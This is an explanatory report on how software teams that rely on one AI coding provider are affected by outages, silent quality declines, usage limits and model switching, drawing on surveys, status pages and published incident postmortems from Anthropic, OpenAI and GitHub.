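# Graceful degradation of software teams that depend on a single AI provider

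## What does it mean for a software team to depend on one AI provider?

Many software teams now do part of their daily work with AI coding assistants, which use an AI model to write, explain, test or review code. The models come from a fairly small group of AI providers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that run the models in data centres and sell access over the internet. A team depends on a single provider when losing that provider's models would interrupt work the team has no other ready way to do.

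Software teams have long relied on outside suppliers for servers, payment processing and code storage. An AI coding assistant is different because it does some of the developers' own work, so a team that loses access to it loses labour as well as equipment. How much labour it loses depends on which tasks the assistant was doing.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that the monthly invoice export leaves out the last day of the month. A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent, an assistant that carries out many steps by itself. The agent searches the code, finds a date comparison that stops one day early, and corrects it. It also writes a test, a short program that runs the export on sample data and fails if the 31st is missing.

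The developer or the agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others must check before it joins the shared code. This triggers automated checks on a separate server, which builds the program, runs all the existing tests and usually scans for security faults, such as a password left in the code or an outside library with a known weakness. Most of these checks are ordinary programs that don't use AI, so they would keep running if every AI provider went offline. The change also goes through code review, in which someone or something other than the author checks it. Normally a human colleague reads the change, and a team may also have an AI model look for bugs and vulnerabilities and post comments. After approval, someone merges the pull request and a release system copies the new version to the shop's servers. If the export starts crashing at midnight, the engineer on call may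 ask an AI assistant to read the error logs and draft a repair, which goes through the same steps more hurriedly.

Assistants are common at nearly all of these points. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), a survey by the code-checking company of 1,149 developers who already used AI at work, 90% said their team or company used it to help with new code, 75% to generate tests, 65% to debug and 55% to review. Use was lower for security repair, with 28% of developers who had tried agents using them to patch vulnerabilities. Jellyfish's *State of Engineering Management Report* (2026), a survey of 636 engineering staff by a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, has much lower figures for testing (31%) and debugging (27%). The two surveys differ too much for either set of figures to be reliable. The Jellyfish survey did, however, find a large rise in the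 use of AI for code review, from 20% in 2025 to 49% in 2026. A team that uses one provider's model to both write and review code can lose help with both at once.

Few teams have taken people out of review entirely. In August 2026 data from more than 1,300 companies, Jellyfish found that AI was the only reviewer for 0.7% of merged pull requests at the median company, and for 3.5% or more at the leading adopters. Agents were much more common as authors, accounting for 48% of pull requests at the top adopters.

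Developers' work has also changed. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and six months later, and 95 people answered both times. Of the participants, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Part of their effort had moved to what Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the assistant, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. These findings reflect engineers' perceptions and predate most of the growth in agents. Still, an outage affects someone who spends the day supervising an assistant differently from someone who consults it now and then, because the supervisory work stops too.

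### The layers that must all work

The assistant can do any of this only when several separate systems work at the same time. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, divides the field into two layers, the models and the tools people use to access them. That division is enough for comparing products, but a team that wants to know what can break needs a more detailed list.

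| Layer | What it does | What a developer notices when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the code, test or review comment | Worse answers, or a model missing from the menu |
| Programming interface | Carries requests from the tool to the model | Error messages or long waits |
| Agent software | Reads files, runs commands and chooses what to send to the model | Crashes, or poor work from a good model after a bad update |
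| Login | Confirms who the user is and what the account covers | A running service that the developer cannot enter |
| Usage quota | Caps how much a person or company may use | A notice to wait or pay more |
| Cloud host | Supplies the computers for the model and the tool | Several services failing together |
| Code host | Stores the code and the pull requests, and often runs the checks | No merging, with AI or without it |

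The seven layers together are less reliable than any one of them. If each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently of the others, all seven would work at once about 99.3% of the time. Over a 30-day month, that means roughly five hours of interruption, compared with 43 minutes for a single layer. These figures are only an illustration, and real layers don't fail independently, but developers get less uptime than the provider's model has.

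Owning several coding tools may give a team little protection, because its developers can choose the same model in each one. Michels and colleagues observe that virtually every serious coding tool can run on models from more than one vendor. The main exception in their inventory is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they list as running only on Anthropic's models. They conclude that lock-in at the model layer is rare, which is a fair account of what the tools permit. A team could still pay for several tools and get all its code from one model. Between June and July 2026, according to Jellyfish, the share of users who worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 16.2 percentage points in Claude Code, 11.4 in GitHub Copilot and 5.5 in Cursor, which are sold by three different companies.

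If Anthropic withdrew that model, all three tools would lose it on the same day, though Copilot and Cursor users could pick another vendor's model from the menu. The effect of a technical fault is harder to predict because different tools can access the same model through different cloud hosts.

A team can also depend on a single company for access to several AI providers. GitHub, the code host, lets paying Copilot subscribers run agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI inside their projects, as heise online reported in *GitHub*. A team can then choose among four providers, but only while GitHub is up.

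### How much code, and how many tools

Nobody has measured what share of the world's new code AI writes. The most quoted figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautions that this figure covers one company and that other research tracks different work.

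JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran the broadest survey, covering more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents estimated on average that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. One in five developers wrote no code without AI.

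DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports a similar level. DX, another seller of measurement software, put the AI-authored share at 52.7% for April to June 2026 across more than 500 organisations, up from 24% at the end of 2025. The method is not precise enough to justify the decimal point. The same report gives 34% for the first quarter of 2026, but an earlier DX newsletter, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, gave a lower figure for that quarter, based on developers' estimates of how much of their merged code AI had written.

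Records of tool activity give lower figures. In July 2026 Jellyfish put the AI-assisted share of merged code at 28% for the median company, even though "assisted" should cover more code than "authored". Some of the difference comes from comparing a median company with an average developer, and some may come from people overestimating or from tools that leave no trace in the records. AI contributes to roughly a quarter to a half of the code at a typical company that tracks this. All three firms sell to software teams, and the customers of DX and Jellyfish care enough about productivity to pay to measure it.

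Frequency of use is less ambiguous, at least among developers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from the same survey, reports that 90% of developers use coding agents at work every week and 68% every day. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that only 37% of respondents used agents daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025, but that survey also included students and academic researchers and asked about work of any kind.

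Most teams appear to have more than one AI tool. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Swamps Gemini Code Assist, Amazon Q Among Engineers* (2025) cites an earlier Jellyfish survey in which 48% of companies used two or more AI coding tools. Sonar found an average of four per team in October 2025, but it counted any tool that respondents or their companies had used over the past year, which surely includes some that people tried once. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI, found that 87% of teams used more than one model. Over half of the respondents also said their organisations were starting to settle on fewer tools.

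None of these surveys counted providers, and a developer who uses two models or four tools may still depend on one company. The closest measure of single-provider dependence is in the JetBrains data, where 31% of developers use Claude Code more than any other coding tool. Those developers would lose their main tool if Anthropic's models stopped working. It is unknown how many of them keep a working second tool.

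### Losing some capacity, or all of it

A team that loses its AI provider would want what engineers of fault-tolerant computers call graceful degradation. A system degrades gracefully if it loses some capacity when a part fails but keeps its essential work going safely. For example, a computer with four processors can lose one and run more slowly, while a computer with only one processor stops when it fails. The designers of the four-processor computer had to plan for this in advance by giving it a way to detect the failed processor, move its work to the other three, and decide which jobs can wait.

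For a software team, the essential work might be keeping the shop online, fixing urgent faults and patching security holes, while new features wait. A team that degrades gracefully continues this work by hand or with a less capable tool, and still checks what it releases. Work stops completely when nobody on duty understands the code well enough to change it safely without the assistant, or when a rule requires an AI review that can't run. A team that keeps releasing at full speed by skipping its checks has also failed to degrade gracefully, even though it looks successful.

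The loss itself can take four forms, and they call for different responses.

- **Outage.** The service fails or nobody can reach it. Developers notice within minutes and usually expect it back the same day.
- **Silent degradation.** The quality of the assistant's work drops while the service still appears to run normally. The team may go on merging its output for weeks before anyone is sure.
- **Rationing.** The service works, but price or quota limits how much a team can use. Michels and colleagues note that paid subscriptions now tend to include a credit allowance that runs down with use of the best models. They also describe three developers whose hundred or so simultaneous agents ran up a bill of about $1.3 million in thirty days.
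- **Withdrawal.** A provider, a government or an employer decides to end access. The service may be in perfect health, and waiting for a repair is pointless.

A real case can fit more than one of these categories. One platform leader told Jellyfish that use of Claude Code took off at work in January 2026, that managers were alarmed by the expense by the end of the month, and that they replaced it with a rate-limited tool. The employer had therefore both withdrawn an assistant and limited the use of its replacement.

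### Measuring what is lost

Comparing a bad afternoon with a bad quarter takes a common unit. Let Q(t) be the team's output at time t as a share of its normal output, so that Q is 1 on an ordinary day and 0 when all work has stopped. The output lost over a disruption of length T is then

L = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − Q(t)) dt

which is the area between the normal line and the actual one. With T in working hours, L is in hours of normal work per developer. An eight-hour outage at 60% of normal output loses 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 hours for each developer, or 32 hours for a team of ten. Total stoppage over the same day would lose all eight.

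The formula helps teams notice losses that build up slowly. Suppose silent degradation reduces output by 5% for six working weeks, or 240 hours. Each developer loses 12 hours, nearly four times as much as the outage took, and perhaps nobody complains. Or suppose a withdrawal cuts output to 60% of normal, and it recovers linearly over those six weeks. Each developer then loses half of 0.4 × 240 hours, or 48 hours.

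The 60% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Jellyfish found that companies in its highest tier of AI adoption merged 67% more pull requests per engineer than those in the lowest. If a top-tier company fell to the bottom tier's rate, its Q would be 1 divided by 1.67, or about 0.6. But this compares different companies, and those in the bottom tier are used to working with little AI, so a team that loses its assistant overnight could do worse.

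A team also has to decide what Q counts, which can greatly change the answer. Pearson (2026), in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, an analysis from the software-measurement company LinearB, reports that 84.5% of pull requests that people wrote without AI were merged within 30 days, against 32.7% of AI-generated ones. Losing the agents would therefore look like a collapse if Q counts pull requests opened, but much milder if it counts pull requests merged. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give a reason to measure late in the process. Using records from 718 firms, they found that assistants and agents raise coding productivity but that the gain does not fully reach software output. For agents, they trace the shortfall to code review, where changes take longer and more of them need revision. A team with a queue of unreviewed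 changes might therefore lose its coding agent for a day and release about as much as usual, while losing its AI reviewer could hurt it more.

Even a well-chosen Q does not measure the quality of the work. A team that skips review during an outage can hold Q at 1 and record no loss, while faults build up that customers will find later. Pearson describes a milder version of this in ordinary conditions. Once a reviewer starts on an AI-generated pull request, the review takes about 194 minutes, compared with 252 for human work. Pearson suspects shallow reading, but an output chart would show the faster reviews as an improvement.

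So quality needs its own figures, such as the share of changes that the team later has to reverse or that cause a failure after release. Security needs separate figures for how many changes went out without a scan and how long known vulnerabilities stayed open. These figures become available late, sometimes months after the assistant is back, and a single missed vulnerability can do more harm than the loss of all the hours in L. Combining them with output in one score would let high output hide serious quality or security problems.

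## How often do AI coding services go down, and why?

Anthropic reported that Claude Code was down for about 1% of the spring of 2026 and a little over 0.6% of the summer. OpenAI reported much less downtime for its coding agent, Codex. A service with 99% uptime is down for 87.6 hours a year. A developer who works 2,000 hours a year would lose about 20 of them if outages were spread evenly across day and night.

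Anthropic and OpenAI publish their uptime and announce faults on status pages. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic reported 99.02% uptime for Claude Code over the previous 90 days (Anthropic, 2026), and by 26 August the figure had risen to 99.38% (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex from December 2025 to March 2026, and later reported 99.94%. The table converts these percentages, and those for each company's programming interface (API), into hours.

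| Service and period | Official uptime | Hours down per year at that rate | Hours lost in a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.02% | 85.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude API, same period | 99.17% | 72.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Code, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 54.3 | 12.4 |
| Claude API, same period | 99.46% | 47.3 | 10.8 |
| Codex, December 2025 to March 2026 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
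| OpenAI APIs, same period | 99.99% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Codex, later in 2026 | 99.94% | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI APIs, later in 2026 | 99.97% | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's incidents also became less frequent. The company logged 27 from 27 May to 10 June and 15 from 12 to 26 August. For 3 to 17 November, Anthropic (2026) listed nine, of which only five affected the models or access to them. The other four involved services such as payments and a meeting assistant. Three two-week periods are weak evidence of a trend, but the decline is consistent with the uptime figures.

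Most of these faults are short. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History*, an independent copy of Anthropic's announcements, lists 25 incidents from late July to early October 2026. The median incident stayed open for 79 minutes and the longest, on 5 August, for just over seven hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February. The length can depend on the model. When several Claude models failed together on 5 June, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after two hours and 21 minutes.

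### How a fault becomes a percentage

Staff at the provider rate the severity of each fault, and the software behind the status page turns the ratings into an uptime figure. Anthropic uses software from Atlassian. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* gives the rule, which amounts to

U = 1 − (M + 0.3P) / T

where U is uptime, M is the minutes of major outage, P the minutes of partial outage and T all the minutes in the period. A partial outage counts for only 30% of its length because it affects only some users. Time that staff rate as "degraded performance" doesn't count at all.

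Discounting partial outages can hide a lot of downtime. Claude Code's 99.38% uptime works out to 13.4 hours of downtime in 90 days, which could mean 13.4 hours when nobody could use it or nearly 45 hours when some people couldn't. In the second case, a developer affected each time would have lost far more than 13.4 hours.

OpenAI's status page runs on incident.io's software, which counts the full length of a partial outage as downtime, according to incident.io's *Uptime calculation*. A two-hour partial outage would therefore take two hours off OpenAI's uptime and 36 minutes off Anthropic's. But incident.io ignores degraded performance too. OpenAI's *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (2026) describes two hours of errors on 27 January that the company rated as degraded performance, and Codex's reported uptime for that quarter was still 100%. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) gives the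 same rating to about four hours of errors in November 2025. The formulas favour Anthropic, so they don't explain OpenAI's higher reported uptime. More lenient ratings by OpenAI might explain some of the difference, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much.

The incident.io software also counts a group of services as up only when every service in it is up. This would explain why OpenAI's uptime figure for ChatGPT as a whole, 99.26%, is lower than the figure for any of its 16 parts. The parts' downtimes add up to about 0.80%, close to the group's 0.74%, so the faults mostly came at different times. A team that needs several of those parts at once can expect uptime closer to the group's figure.

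Companies that use Atlassian's status pages can post an incident without marking any service as down, which leaves the uptime percentage unchanged, and they can edit past downtime. Atlassian promotes the uptime display with the line "Now your status page can be used as a sales tool as well." Anthropic's figures are unflattering enough that it probably hasn't used these options much.

GitHub applies the same weights as Atlassian. When it announced them, GitHub also stopped counting failures of other companies' models against Copilot, because users can often switch to another model. Those failures now have their own line on the status page, so Copilot may be listed as healthy even when a developer's usual model is down. Silent degradation may not appear on any of these pages.

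### Why incident days overstate downtime

Independent trackers often give much worse figures. On 23 October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* listed Claude's uptime over 90 days as 85.33%, with incidents on 44 days. The tracker gave the typical incident length as 71 minutes, so counting all 44 days as lost, which would give an uptime of 51%, would overstate the downtime. If all 51 incidents in the period had lasted 71 minutes, they would have totalled about 60 hours, or less than 3% of the time. A few lasted far longer, including an incident involving errors on Anthropic's website for API customers that stayed open for more than six days, but a fault on that site does not necessarily stop anyone from coding.

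Counting the hours in which any incident was open has the same problem. For July 2026, Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* lists 433 such hours out of 744, or 58% of the month. The count includes every OpenAI product and every severity, so a billing error for advertisers counts the same as a failed model. An incident also stays open until someone closes it, often well after the service has recovered. These counts show how often something at a company is broken, but to estimate lost work, a team would need its own record of failed requests, because the official percentage is too coarse and the incident count is too broad.

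### Do faults come during working hours?

Claude incidents seem to cluster in working hours, whereas the estimate of 20 lost hours assumed that faults come evenly around the clock. Of the 25 incidents on Pingoru's list, 23 began on weekdays, compared with about 18 if they were evenly spread. Twelve began between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), which in summer is morning in New York and afternoon in London. An even spread would put about five in those hours.

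Anthropic's log for 27 May to 10 June has no such peak. Four of its 27 incidents began in that five-hour window, slightly fewer than an even spread would give. Twenty-two began on weekdays, against an expected 20. The weekday pattern appears in both lists but is weak in the earlier one. It could be due to heavier demand, engineers releasing changes on working days, or staff noticing and announcing faults more quickly during working hours.

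A team can still work out how much the timing of faults might matter. At 99% uptime, a service is down for 87.6 hours a year. If the rate of downtime were twice as high in the team's working hours as over the whole year, each developer would lose 40 hours a year. If all the downtime fell in working hours, each would lose the full 87.6.

### The Claude outage of 29 September 2026

An outage on a Tuesday in September shows why a single start and end time can mislead. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) describes most of it. Errors began at 14:00 UTC (10 a.m. in New York). Anthropic posted its first notice 21 minutes later, warning that users might see failed requests or have to sign in again. By 14:36 its engineers had dealt with the original errors, and existing conversations mostly worked.

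A separate fault was still stopping many people from signing in. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many services, was unavailable. Users also had trouble starting new Claude Code sessions and uploading files. At 15:00 Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out. A developer who tried the usual fix of restarting the program and logging back in could have been locked out of a tool that had started working again.

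Most services had recovered at 14:59, a minute before that warning appeared. *Is Claude down for you?* (Schenck, 2026) repeated the warning at 15:08. Anthropic announced the recovery at 15:11 and added that some messages from the previous hour might not have been saved. According to Pingoru's copy of the later updates, Anthropic closed the incident at 16:27.

The outage lasted about 36 minutes for developers who were already signed in and up to 59 minutes for those who needed to sign in. A tracker that counts until the incident closes would record more than two hours. Anthropic gave no cause in its updates.

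Login had failed on its own before. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) reports that the company's main database slowed badly after routine maintenance on 11 March. New sign-ins to Claude Code failed for nearly three hours, but the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) records that on 15 April the API recovered and people already signed in to Claude Code could work, but nobody else could log in. A team with API access, which doesn't depend on the same sign-in, could have kept working through most of both faults. API access would have helped less on 28 April, when the API also had authentication errors, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

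### How the faults start and spread

Most entries in Anthropic's logs include times but no cause. GitHub publishes fuller accounts, and a fault there can stop a team's AI tools and its ordinary work at the same time. GitHub's availability report for April 2026 describes ten incidents, several of which began with a change GitHub itself had made (GitHub, 2026).

On 9 April, an updated client program began sending three to four times as many requests to one of GitHub's internal services. The extra traffic exceeded a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one customer may make in a given time. The limit should have applied only to the installation that exceeded it, but a bug applied it to every user of Copilot's coding agent. Later that day, a second bug kept the block in place after the limit had expired, so the agent failed again after recovering. About 84% of requests for new sessions were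 delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub's engineers noticed within 15 minutes but did not restore full service until 20:36 UTC, more than 11 hours after the first delays. They did so by switching off the faulty stored record of past limits and giving each installation its own allowance.

On 22 April a configuration change cut the connection between Copilot and its databases. Copilot's cloud agent and its chat on the GitHub website stopped working for three hours, and for another hour in some regions.

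The next day GitHub had a fault in its domain name system (DNS), which translates the names of services into network addresses. Engineers had recently added a way of balancing traffic to cope with growth, and under a particular pattern of load it made the DNS servers in one data centre fail. Copilot, code storage, automated checks and deployments all had trouble at the same time because they relied on those servers to look up addresses. About 7% of requests to Copilot's AI models failed. Many programs still had copies of addresses they had recently looked up, which limited the damage. Undoing the configuration change, the usual remedy, didn't work, so engineers had to restart the DNS servers.

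Repairs can also make a fault worse. On 1 April an automated upgrade disrupted the messaging system behind GitHub's code search, and results began to go out of date. While engineers were fixing that, an unintended release wiped the information the system used to route searches, and search failed completely for two hours and 20 minutes.

An incident on 20 April stopped GitHub's standard security scan from starting on newly opened pull requests for about four and a half hours. Developers would have seen no scan result and no error from the scanner.

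Coding agents are part of the reason for the strain. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, writes that the company began work in October 2025 on increasing its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had decided that it needed a thirtyfold increase (GitHub, 2026). He attributes most of this to a sharp rise in agents' work since December. One pull request can involve storage, permissions, search, automated checks and several databases. When one of these slows down, queues build up, and programs that retry failed requests add more traffic. Anonymous scraping can also cause overloads. On 27 April, automated searches from more than 600,000 internet addresses overwhelmed GitHub's search system. GitHub (2026) counted nine more incidents in May, while traffic was still growing quickly.

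A fault at one company can also disrupt another company's service. On 20 July 2026, a partial GitHub outage disrupted OpenAI's Codex for about three hours, mainly its web version and code review, according to Pingoru. On 28 August, a fault at a cloud supplier interrupted the web version of Claude Code, also for about three hours, as Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) shows. Neither fault was in the AI model. Providers can also fail on the same day without a known shared cause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on 3 September.

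AI tools that check code can fail along with the tools that write it. Many of Anthropic's services broke on 13 November, and its security scans and reviews were still running late after Claude Code's error rate had returned to normal. Scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and some never ran.

### The GitHub fault that undid finished work

In all of these outages, teams lost access to a service and could resume work once it was restored. But a separate GitHub fault on 23 April 2026, the same afternoon as the DNS failure, damaged customers' code.

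It affected the merge queue, which busy projects use to add approved pull requests to the shared code in order. The queue can combine several pull requests into a group. Many teams also use a "squash" merge, which condenses all the small steps of a pull request into one. After a change at GitHub, squash merging a group of more than one pull request could silently remove the work of an earlier one. In the online shop from the earlier example, a colleague's unrelated change to the checkout page could have erased a developer's already merged fix to the invoice export.

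GitHub's queue produced these faulty merges from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). The queue kept accepting work throughout, and GitHub didn't post a public notice until 19:50, three hours and 45 minutes after the faulty merges began. Fedorov reported that they affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, which store each project's code. The monthly report doesn't include this incident among its ten numbered ones, but it does mention Fedorov's separate account.

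GitHub still had every original change in storage, but the main version of the code was wrong in the affected projects, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. Teams had to work out which changes had disappeared and restore them by hand, as The Stack's *github bug messed up customer code coo plays down incident* describes. Two days later, Ryan Oksenhorn of Zipline, a drone-delivery company, complained that his team was still cleaning up and that GitHub had not helped it find the affected pull requests.

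The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* treats the fault as a breach of data integrity, the promise that a service will store what its customers gave it. That seems right, and it makes the fault more serious than a longer outage might have been. Developers who can't merge know to wait, but here they had every reason to think their changes were in place. Anyone who started new work from the main version that afternoon built on code with pieces missing. If one of those pieces was a security fix, the vulnerability was back while the team's records showed it as fixed. Code review offered little protection, because reviewers had approved each change before the queue combined them. To find the damage, someone had to compare the code after each merge with what the reviewers had approved.

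## What happens when the assistant stays online but gets worse?

Silent degradation can do more harm to code than an outage, because developers keep merging the assistant's work without being warned to check it more carefully. Suppose a team merges 100 AI-written changes a week, five of them contain a serious bug, and the team's tests and reviewers catch four of the five, so one bug a week reaches customers. If silent degradation doubles the number of buggy changes for six weeks and the checks work as well as before, 12 bugs reach customers instead of six. A one-day outage would delay about 20 changes and add no bugs, as long as nobody skipped the checks to catch up. The checks may also get weaker, because people tend to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while.

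Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such declines in its own products, and OpenAI has published one.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or erratic. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming feature that would let Claude take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Conversations that reached the wrong server tended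 to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. For customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, the rate peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

On 25 August a wrong setting began to corrupt output on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token and chooses among the most likely. The wrong setting occasionally gave a nonsensical token a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. Sonnet 4 had this problem until 2 September. The larger Opus 4.1 had it for a shorter time. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) puts that time at 56.5 hours, based on Anthropic's notice.

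The remaining fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return the wrong ones and miss the best. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The fault affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, for about ten days and Opus 3 until 12 September. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests affected by either TPU fault.

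Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so test scores barely moved. The company also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live service. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. The three faults also produced such different symptoms that the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described the Sonnet 4 routing fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began and five days after the main fix.

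### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in response to six weeks of complaints about Claude Code. This time the problems were in the agent software, and the API was unaffected. Two of the three causes were deliberate changes to settings.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. High effort had sometimes made the program look frozen, and it used up customers' quotas faster. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort. The program displayed a message about the change, and users could switch back to high, but most didn't. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days.

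Anthropic made the other deliberate change on 16 April, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model with each request. It added an instruction to keep remarks between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

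Between those two decisions, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. A change released on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it cleared reasoning again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of its own reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug also used up quotas faster. Human and automated code review and several kinds of tests missed it, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.6, one of the models the bug had affected, didn't find it, but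 Opus 4.7 did when it had the surrounding code.

The account does not include the share of requests affected by any of the three changes. It repeats Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality for speed when it lowered the effort setting, and developers who kept the default got worse code. Some users suspected that the real aim was to save computing power, and Orosz's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* (2026) raised the same possibility. Anthropic told *Fortune* that computing power was scarce across the industry, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), but no published evidence settles whether saving it was the aim.

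The strongest outside evidence came from a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the individual actions an agent takes). She found that Claude had shifted from reading the relevant files before editing to editing straight away. InfoQ observes that her findings fit Anthropic's three causes well, although Anthropic didn't confirm every claim. Logs of this size can be much more reliable evidence of a change in behaviour than anyone's memory of how the tool used to work.

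### What OpenAI found in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found much less. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reported no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and removed those machines. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. They were connecting more outside tools, which tended to lower performance. Codex also did worse in long conversations that it had summarised several times to save space, and these were becoming more common.

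In their investigation, OpenAI's engineers tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and reviewed over 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model, but they missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer known as johnzfitch, traces a problem to a security step that ran whenever Codex started. The fault reached users on 1 October, 30 days before OpenAI published its findings, and remained until January 2026.

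### Limits, delays and weaker substitutes

Providers also ration their models openly. Subscribers to Anthropic's more expensive plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on its Fable models, after which they must buy credits or choose another model. Subscribers to cheaper plans need credits to use Fable at all. These limits can interrupt work suddenly. In The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints, one subscriber reported using up OpenAI's reintroduced five-hour Codex limit in less than an hour.

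There is little public evidence on how much busy periods slow these services. Tibo mentions that OpenAI was changing how it spread Codex traffic to reduce delays under heavy load, which implies that there were some. But Tibo also says response times had improved overall. Safety checks can cause delays at any time of day. In June 2026 OpenAI told users whose requests needed extra checks that they could retry with a faster, less capable model. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned that option and warned only that a response might take longer.

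Automatic substitution is harder to notice, and users don't always see a notice about it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a switch with a clear notice. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a notice and a log entry when Codex switches models. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a switch in ChatGPT with no notice in the conversation, although Vaughan says a help page documents it.

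| What triggers the switch | What answers instead | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| A safety check flags a request to Opus 5 or 5.5 | An older Claude model | A notice, and a label on the answer |
| A safety check flags a Codex request as a cybersecurity risk (April 2026) | GPT-5.2 | A notice, and the model's name in the logs |
| A ChatGPT subscriber uses up 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours (June 2026) | A "mini" model | No change on screen, according to Vaughan |
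| Claude Code passes part of a task to a helper agent | Sometimes the cheaper Haiku | Only an entry in the detailed logs, according to users whom InfoQ cites |

Anthropic's checks cover everything Opus reads, including files, so a document in a project can trigger a switch to a weaker model even if the developer's request was harmless. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

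A flagged API request goes to another model only if the customer has arranged for it. The API returns status code 200, which normally means success, with a note that the model stopped. If a team's automated review checks only the status code, it could record a refusal as a finished review.

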